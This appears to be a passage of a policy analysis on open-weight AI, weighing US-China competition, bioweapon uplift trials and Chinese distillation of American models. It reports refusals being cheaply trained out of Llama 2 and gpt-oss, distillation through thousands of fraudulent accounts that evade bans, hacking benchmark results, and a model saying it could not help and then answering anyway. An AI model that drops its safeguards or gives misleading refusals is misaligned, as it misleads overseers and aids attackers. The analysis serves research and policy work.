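If Congress prohibited the release of powerful weights, Meta and Amazon would have to obey, but the Chinese company Moonshot would not. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that penalising open models in the United States would give other countries the lead in them. A rule against using Chinese models would apply to American companies and agencies. It could reduce their dependence on China, but China's army would keep its access to models, and terrorists could ignore the rule.

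The administration has kept the two apart. In early August, it completed a framework for reviewing new models, under which it asks companies to submit closed models voluntarily before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly does not restrict open models that have already been released. AI lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the use of Chinese models was a separate "access and procurement fight".

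That fight has so far produced proposals. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. A listing might not have stopped Americans from using the models, since the list controls exports to a company, not downloads from it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in July, when the model's developer, Zhipu, was already on the list.

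Members of Congress have focused on what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill of 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models and software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Department of Defense that also covers "derivative models", including those trained on a Chinese model's outputs. That ban could therefore apply to the Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, even though Meta made the original weights. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

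In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder idea, requiring American companies to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Qwen. The company said that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the few Chinese ones through American providers. It was unclear whether the plan had much support within the administration. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China and is investigating companies' use of Chinese AI, welcomed the plan.

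Disclosure would take little effort, and some customers would want to know. But Remler had already argued in August that labels would be meaningless without good public test results for context. Customers who read that a company uses Qwen would learn where the model came from, but not whether the company retrained it or where it runs. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, says it "substantially retrained" the version of Qwen that it uses. The government would also have to explain its own use of a Chinese model, since Reuters found in September that a federal website was using one from Alibaba to search proposed regulations.

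On 24 November the Commerce Department added Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, to the Entity List. The listing concerned chips rather than open weights. Officials suspected a network of Asian companies of diverting advanced AI processors to China, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Alibaba denies that Apex diverted any and says it will fight the decision, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026).

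The US government's strictest action on model access in 2026 applied to closed American models. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. No government could enforce such an order against a model whose weights were already public.

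### When the argument changes sides

The China argument can support either releasing or withholding American models because it concerns the United States' position relative to China. Publishing an American model helps China to the extent that the model is better than what Chinese developers already have, and helps the United States to the extent that people would otherwise have built on a Chinese model. In 2023 the benefit to China looked large and the benefit to the United States looked small. By late 2025 this had reversed for the kinds of models that American companies were willing to publish.

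The bioterrorism argument against release doesn't become an argument for release in the same way. A model that could help an amateur cause a pandemic is just as dangerous whether it comes from the United States or China, although a second such model adds less danger than the first. The law firm Mishcon de Reya made a related criticism of Anthropic. It argued that Anthropic, which sells models to the American government, objects to the wrong state having the capability. That objection, it said, may be correct as American policy but "is not a safety argument".

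Beijing's position changed similarly. While Chinese companies were behind, they gained foreign users by publishing weights and gave up little by doing so. As the companies approached the frontier, officials began to discuss keeping the best models at home, for reasons of control and security similar to those of Llama's American opponents.

The reversal depends on the model as well as on which country leads. It holds for models like Ergo, which China can already match, but not for the best closed ones, such as Claude Fable 5.2. This is a problem for people who want to release American models to counter China, because a model clearly worse than Kimi will win few users, and any model good enough to win many by being clearly better will also give Chinese developers something new. The United States can gain most safely by releasing models about as good as China's best. The popularity of gpt-oss-120b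 and Nemotron makes the problem less severe, because it suggests that developers will choose an American model for its size, licence or origin even if a Chinese one scores higher.

Remler's approach in *Red Lines* would avoid some of this instability. He wants the government to judge Chinese models by what they can do, whether or not an American model is better. He argues that policy based on relative rankings leads to complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. His advice works well for threats such as hacking, where a Chinese model could do damage even if an American one was stronger. It is not enough to decide whether to release an American model to compete with Qwen, because the benefit depends on how good Qwen is.

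## How much open weights would help a bioterrorist

AI models help beginners a great deal with biology questions and written plans. But the largest trial in a real laboratory found no clear increase in the number of beginners who finished the work. That trial used models from mid-2025, and the best open-weight models now do better on general tests.

### What each kind of test can show

Knowledge tests ask a model questions and compare its score with experts' scores. They are cheap and easy to repeat, so developers rely on them heavily. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Even if a model scores high, a beginner might not ask it the right questions or notice a wrong answer.

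In planning tests, participants write a plan for a biological attack, some with a model and some with only the internet, and experts grade the plans. But a highly graded plan can still fail at the first practical step.

In laboratory trials, people do the work with harmless materials. These trials come closest to a real attack, but they are slow and expensive. They also leave out much of what a terrorist would have to do, such as getting materials without attracting attention.

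Any of these tests can mislead without a comparison group that uses only ordinary public sources. The model's answers also have to be right to provide any uplift, however confident they sound, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

### The first studies

The best-known early experiment on an open-weight model comes from Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access...* Seventeen people, ranging from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, had one to three hours with two versions of Llama 2, Meta's own and one retrained for about $200 to stop refusing. Participants pretended to be bioterrorists, stated their aims openly and tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 flu virus. The researchers chose that virus because most people now have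 some immunity to it, so a new pandemic would be unlikely.

Meta's version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the retrained version almost always tried to help. Nobody got all the information they needed, though one person came close. The models also invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of time.

The experiment is good evidence that refusals are cheap to remove, but poor evidence of uplift. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that it had no comparison with using the internet alone. Participants could also search the web during the experiment, so nobody can tell how much of what they learned came from Llama.

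One of the researchers later answered critics in an online discussion. The researcher agreed that a search-engine group would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had considered and rejected the idea. The researcher also conceded that the paper did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by its main claim, which was about future models. The researcher argued that a model is useful because it acts as a cheap expert tutor, even if everything it says is already in print.

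A critic objected that the experiment hardly mattered if the claim was about future models. The researcher called this "not an unreasonable criticism" and said the demonstration was meant partly for policymakers who might not see that a model could help non-experts.

In the same discussion, the researcher recalled that, as a newcomer to a laboratory, they had mostly needed answers to ordinary questions, such as how to check that a step had worked. A critic pointed out that anyone could ask a closed model such questions, and that there would be no reason to block them. If most of the help a terrorist needs looks like ordinary laboratory advice, keeping weights private prevents little of it, unless closed services also restrict questions about ordinary biology.

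Two larger studies, both published in January 2024, did include internet-only groups. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people, including experts and novices, plan biological attacks. Access to a chatbot made no statistically significant difference to the plans' scores, which were slightly lower with one of the two chatbots and slightly higher with the other. Participants used the public versions and complained about refusals, so the study is weak evidence about a downloaded model with its refusals removed.

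OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students on tasks involved in creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. If the difference between the groups is real, GPT-4 helped experts more than students, contrary to the usual worry that AI will help novices most.

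### Better plans in 2025 and 2026

Newer models have produced much clearer results in planning tests. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. *How to solve AI biosecurity* puts the improvement at 2.53 times.

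In one of Anthropic's 2025 trials, even the best plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic also ran these trials itself and has a stake in the results. But the trials included groups with only internet access, and the results are what one would expect given how much models have improved since 2023.

Anthropic has since tested experts as well. Later in 2025, biologists with PhDs did about twice as well on a virus reconstruction task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in two trials, one on virology protocols and the other on a catastrophic scenario. Experts with the model scored 0.64 out of 1, while those with only the internet scored 0.37, but none of the plans was judged fully workable.

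Two months later, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company treated the model as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new ones, though less clearly than earlier models had.

Once downloaded, an open-weight model is in effect a model without safeguards. On Raschka's general index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has already matched Claude Fable 5.1. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with added classifiers, and Mythos 5.1 is the successor to Mythos 5. If Kimi is as good at biology as it is in general, people can already download something close to what Anthropic was worried about in June. That assumption is very uncertain, and Anthropic's warning concerned well-resourced groups, not lone attackers.

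### Beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether better answers lead to better laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

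The tasks used a harmless virus to imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, so they had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The graders did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

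The other measures mostly favoured AI:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference among regular attenders was statistically significant. People with AI also successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

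Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models often got genetic sequences and materials wrong, and beginners were unlikely to notice.

The trial is the best evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not enable beginners to do the work of virologists, but it is much weaker evidence that they made no difference. Forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two smaller laboratory trials, one with eight people at Anthropic and one with ten by Romero-Severson and colleagues, also found no significant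 difference, but they had little chance of detecting one with so few participants.

Hong and colleagues also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process. These are some of the hardest parts of a real project, so an attacker would be less likely to succeed than the trial's participants. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use the model outside working hours.

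Results on computer-based tasks are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of difficult biology questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that seems to be an odds ratio, since accuracy was about three and a half times as high. On a test of long written answers in virology, however, the two groups did about equally well.

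Anyone who judged the danger from the computer-based results alone would therefore have overestimated how much AI helped people in the laboratory. The gap between computer-based and laboratory results may shrink as models get better at sequences and people get better at using the models.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

The laboratory trial used closed models, but OpenAI has tested how dangerous an open-weight model could become. Before the company released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as capable as possible at biological misuse (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a new model refused harmful requests, which is not very useful when anyone can train the model to stop refusing.

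The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests, until it almost never refused. This did not make it noticeably less capable. Then they trained it further on biology questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and taught it to use a web browser better.

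On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse requests. It scored lower than o3 on the others. The two models scored about the same on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk. The retrained model was good at answering written questions but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

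It was generally the best of the open-weight models the researchers tested, though not by much. On SecureBio's tests, it beat DeepSeek's R1 with a browser by roughly three to five points. Its real lead was probably smaller, because the researchers did not give the other models the same extra training.

OpenAI considered these results when deciding to release gpt-oss. Under its policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that threshold, even after retraining.

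This is a much better way to test an open-weight model than counting refusals, and it assumed an attacker with far more money and skill than most terrorists have. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision. The tests also had no human participants, so they measured gpt-oss's knowledge rather than how much it would help anyone.

OpenAI's margin was also narrow. When it published gpt-oss, it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as having reached the High level. The reassurance therefore applies to gpt-oss and similar models, not to models a generation later.

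OpenAI's tests can be combined with the laboratory trial because Hong and colleagues gave their participants o3, among other models. If a retrained gpt-oss knew about as much biology as o3, a beginner who downloaded it would probably have done no better than the people with AI in that trial. This is an inference from two separate studies, but neither provides more direct evidence of how much an open-weight model would help in a laboratory.

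### What is known about Kimi K3

Later open-weight models are much stronger, but there is much less public evidence about what they can do in biology. The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), focused on hacking.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) included a biology test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Kimi K3 answered 88.9% correctly, compared with 86.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 85.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

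That score is less alarming than it looks. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, is far weaker than Kimi K3 at most things but scored within four points of it, so the test is probably too easy to separate modern models. The test also has a known flaw, which is that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. Agarwal ran the audit alone and did not publish Kimi's answers to individual questions, so others cannot check them.

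In April 2026, SecureBio gave an early version of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 a harder test of practical virology problems. It scored 52%, higher than any human expert who had taken the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on that test would be much more informative than the 88.9% on the easier questions.

Agarwal's results show that downloading Kimi K3 removes Moonshot's filter but not the model's own refusals. When Agarwal sent the biology questions to Moonshot's service, the filter blocked 93.1% of them, although they were harmless. A copy of the same weights on another company's servers had no such filter. In a separate test, that copy refused 86.5% of unsafe requests and only 4% of harmless ones, so the model's own refusals work fairly well until someone trains them out.

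Refusal rates can also make a model look safer than it is. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes said it could not help and then gave much of the answer, which CTC Sentinel calls "hedged compliance". In November, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a new family of open models, reported testing Kimi K3 on 88 safety tasks, with another AI grading the answers. Tests like these mostly measure how a model behaves as published. They are useful to a company choosing a chatbot but less informative about what a terrorist could do with a retrained copy.

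### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering by training several small language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text.

The strongest filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. It cut about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. A more careful version sent suspicious documents to a second program, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did just as well on unrelated subjects.

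The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. After 10,000 steps, the models still did poorly on questions about it. Earlier defences, added after a model had been trained, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training the filtered models on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

But 10,000 steps is not a lot. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which a small group could rent, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that going further would cost little more. They think finding good training material would be harder, because the harmless set they used cost its creators more than $200,000. A terrorist group might struggle to assemble a dangerous one, while a state's weapons programme would probably have its own experts and documents.

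Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the model a scientific summary containing the answer, because the model could then answer well. A filtered model with a search tool could do the same with anything it found online. The researchers point out that a person with that search tool could look up the facts too, which limits the uplift. But a model might still explain a difficult paper to someone who could not understand it alone.

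A method called circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous text, worked better against this attack. Models with this defence mostly failed to use the supplied answers. But none of the defences worked when the researchers combined further training with supplied information.

OpenAI got a less encouraging result from a milder filter. For gpt-oss, it removed some hazardous material and cut several biology data sets roughly in half. The model then did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. A model can still learn a fact when half the documents containing it are removed, but not when all of them are, so the two results are compatible.

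The main uncertainty is whether thorough filtering would work on a frontier model. The largest models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, and the tests were multiple-choice or similar. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it learned. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* also warns that in specialised models trained on DNA and proteins, harmful knowledge can survive filtering and common techniques can recover it.

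Even so, filtering would probably hinder an amateur more than an expert, and amateurs are the people the bioterrorism argument is mostly about.

### Evidence from actual misuse

The best-documented cases of suspicious use in 2026 point to states, not terrorists. In September, Anthropic disclosed five cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of them involved research on making dangerous viruses more dangerous, which scientists also do for legitimate reasons. Anthropic said the cases showed that "state actors of concern" were doing significant research of this kind and routinely getting around its access controls. It did not take the cases as a sign that a biological attack was imminent.

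This weakens the case that closed models are safe, because the people involved got access to Claude despite those controls. But if they had used Kimi K3 on their own machines, there might have been nothing to disclose.

For the same reason, a lack of reports of terrorists using open-weight models is only mildly reassuring. Police might find a downloaded model on a suspect's computer after an arrest, but a failed attempt might never be discovered.

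Experts are more worried than the laboratory results alone would justify. In a September survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They may well be right about the next few years, but a survey cannot measure how much of that risk comes from published weights.

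### A trial that could settle the question

The missing experiment is a larger version of the laboratory trial, with three groups. One would have only the internet. Another would also have the best open-weight model, with its refusals trained out. The third would have a leading closed model with its normal safeguards, which participants could try to get around. The tasks could be the harmless ones Hong and colleagues used, as long as the closed model's safeguards responded to them as they would to a terrorist's requests.

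If about 6.6% of people finish without AI, a standard calculation shows that a trial would need roughly 320 people per group, or nearly 1,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A longer trial would need fewer because more people would have time to finish. Any such trial should also include some people with a year or two of laboratory training, since OpenAI's 2024 results suggest that they might gain more from AI than beginners. It would be expensive, but probably much cheaper than training a frontier model.

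If the open-weight group did much better than the other two, the bioterrorism case for withholding such weights would be strong. If the closed-model group did just as well as the open-weight group, the closed model's safeguards would be adding little, and keeping weights private would not do much to stop a terrorist. If neither AI group did clearly better than the internet-only group, opponents of release would lose their main factual claim about that generation of models, though someone would have to repeat the trial for the next generation.

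## Whether withholding American weights holds China back

A Chinese company that could not download an American model could still get similar abilities by training its own model, using published research or answers bought from a closed American model. China's spies could also try to steal weights. Keeping American weights private slows China only if all of these routes are slower or worse than a download. They mostly aren't for the models American companies publish today, but they probably are for the best closed models, especially in hacking.

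### What Chinese developers took from Llama

The best-known early case is Yi, which the start-up 01.AI released in November 2023. TechNode (2023) reported that a developer on Hugging Face had noticed that Yi had the same structure as Meta's Llama, except that 01.AI had renamed two tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up a model. 01.AI admitted an "oversight" over the names, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. The New York Times later wrote that the company had built on Meta's technology.

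01.AI had copied Llama's architecture, the plan for how a model's weights fit together, but not the weights themselves. In *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, the company says it trained Yi from scratch on three trillion tokens of text. The difference matters because Meta had used its computing power to produce the weights, while the architecture was already public. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reviewed Llama 2's main changes to the standard design of 2017 and found that Meta had invented none of them. Google researchers had published several, and a team at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology had published the method for keeping track of word order.

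01.AI thanks the Llama community for reducing the work of building a model, because software written for Llama also works with 01.AI's own model, Yi. Far fewer people would have written that software if they could not have downloaded Llama. But 01.AI still had to assemble its own data and pay for its own training.

DeepSeek used Llama's weights only for student models in distillation, training them on answers from its own model, R1. *Symbolic or Numerical?* (2025) tested one of these students, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, on physics problems. *AraReasoner* (2025) lists four others, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, that range from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Without Llama, DeepSeek would have had fewer small models to offer, but it would still have had R1. Alibaba also made a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which could probably have replaced the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

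Qwen has since taken over much of Llama's role, and researchers who wanted to build another ChatBIT would not need Llama. The procurement documents that Cheung and Lau found show what the Chinese army wanted to buy, but not how well it worked. Even so, they make it likely that the army would still have a usable language model if every American company stopped publishing weights.

### Training a model at home

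To train a model from scratch, a company needs a lot of text, engineers who know the methods, and chips. The methods cost almost nothing because American and Chinese researchers publish them. The chips are expensive, but it is hard to say by how much. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million, a figure that alarmed investors in American AI companies. American security agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data taken from American models. It also leaves out the cost of experiments before the final training run.

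CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Kimi beat OpenAI's gpt-oss on seven of eight tests. On a set of real software problems, for example, it solved 56.2% and gpt-oss solved 42.6%. gpt-oss did better only on one of the two hacking tests, where it scored 49.5% and Kimi scored 40.0%. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss private, Chinese developers would have lost little except perhaps some help with hacking.

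The closed models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were still ahead of Kimi on hacking and software, although both were months old by then.

These scores cannot show how Moonshot made Kimi so good. If Moonshot relied heavily on answers from closed American models, then Chinese progress still depends on American AI, though not on American weights.

### Theft

If China stole the weights of a closed model, it would get everything that publication would give it, without paying for training. It would have to pay for the spying, and the cost would depend on how well the American company protects its files. Zuckerberg and Marc Andreessen have both argued as if China could already steal such weights, or soon would.

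There is little public evidence that China has stolen the weights of American models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. The closest documented case is that of a former Google engineer, whom the Justice Department indicted in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Trade secrets can save a rival a lot of engineering, but they are not a working model. Yusuf Mahmood, who testified to the House committee on China in April 2026, warned of "increasingly aggressive methods to steal and subvert American AI", but the first method he discussed was distillation, which uses a model's outputs and doesn't require its weights.

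A competent thief would keep quiet, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that China has not stolen any weights. The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence. Anthropic says several of them have sent it millions of questions through fake accounts. A company that had Claude's weights would have little reason to do this, because it could generate as many of Claude's answers as it liked on its own chips. Those companies probably did not have the weights of the models they were questioning. China's intelligence services might have weights that they do not share with companies, and no public evidence rules that out.

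### Distillation through paid access

Distilling a closed model can be simple. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model to get 10,750 examples in two languages, and training Qwen2.5-72B on those examples.

Reuters found this project in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. AsiaOne carried the findings in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to companies short of chips because they could pay for one expensive answer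 and reuse it many times. But the Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on whoever had the better model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed published account of distillation by Chinese companies. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it said that three Chinese laboratories had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

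The laboratories bought access from resellers that spread requests across many accounts, so that a new account could replace each one Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, because a student model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

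Anthropic says it linked each campaign to a laboratory with high confidence, using internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check those records, and Anthropic competes with all three laboratories. OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks that February, and Google described one campaign of 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

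Nobody has published what the campaigns cost. At an assumed ten cents per exchange, 16 million exchanges would cost $1.6 million, far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model.

Publishing the weights would make distillation even easier. A developer with its own copy of the teacher needs no fake accounts and can see the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word, which teaches a student more than the chosen word alone. Keeping the weights private removes these advantages, but Chinese developers still have a cheap method that has apparently worked well enough for them to use it millions of times.

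### How much distillation explains

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were Alibaba, StepFun, Z.ai and the three laboratories that Anthropic had accused. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but wrote that these campaigns were "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

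The agencies listed the American models that each company had supposedly used. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of V3 and R1 and targeted models including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5. All three came out after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1, so their answers could have improved only later versions. The dates fit better with an earlier report, described by Just Security, that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024.

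The agencies also said that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been out for only about five weeks when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and it was offline for nearly three of them. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers late in training, but it must have built most of Kimi K3 without them. The agencies accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models in all, so it could have used answers from the others.

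When US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with their Chinese counterparts in Chengdu in July, the Chinese officials called it a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. After the September advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies had written that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but presented no direct evidence that Beijing had ordered them. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models.

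People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Neither side has published a measurement, and counting exchanges cannot provide one, because a few well-chosen answers might teach a model more than millions of answers that resemble one another. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were under 1% of the total Anthropic reported, but about 14 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project.

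### The tests of Kimi K3

A joint evaluation by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, in July 2026 gives some idea of what a leading Chinese model still lacked. The evaluators used two main tests of hacking and did not test biology.

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

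| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Flaws that gave arbitrary code execution | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

Kimi K3 finished the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, but it was further from finishing than that suggests because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed explains. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

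The evaluators called the results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. The simulated network was deliberately built with a way in, and it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The evaluators also gave the model its initial access. They switched off the extra safeguards on the American models, so the comparison reflects what those models can do rather than what a paying customer can get them to do.

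That is the right comparison for a decision about publishing weights, because anyone who downloads a model can leave such safeguards out. In July, publishing a leading American model would have given China's hackers an ability that Kimi K3 did not show at all on ExploitBench. The evaluators did not express the gap in months, and it may have narrowed since. Kimi K3 was a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June, and Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

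The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on hacking than on general tests. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of advanced hacking. This is plausible, but the evaluation was not designed to test it. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, or tuned Kimi K3 to popular tests, as Clark suspects.

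If The Decoder is right, a closed model's safeguards also limit what rivals can learn from it. The same might be true of dangerous biology, which Anthropic also blocks. A distilled Chinese model might then be less useful to a terrorist than its general scores suggest, but nobody has published a test of this.

### Are chips the real limit?

Anthropic argues that Chinese progress does not prove that export controls on chips have failed. Training a model takes advanced chips, and so does large-scale distillation, because the developer still has to train the student model. In this view, a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back more than anything else. Amodei argued in September that better controls on chips and distillation would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*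 (2026), Chinese experts said he was protecting his company from cheaper competitors. He does have a commercial interest, but it has no bearing on whether Chinese developers are short of chips.

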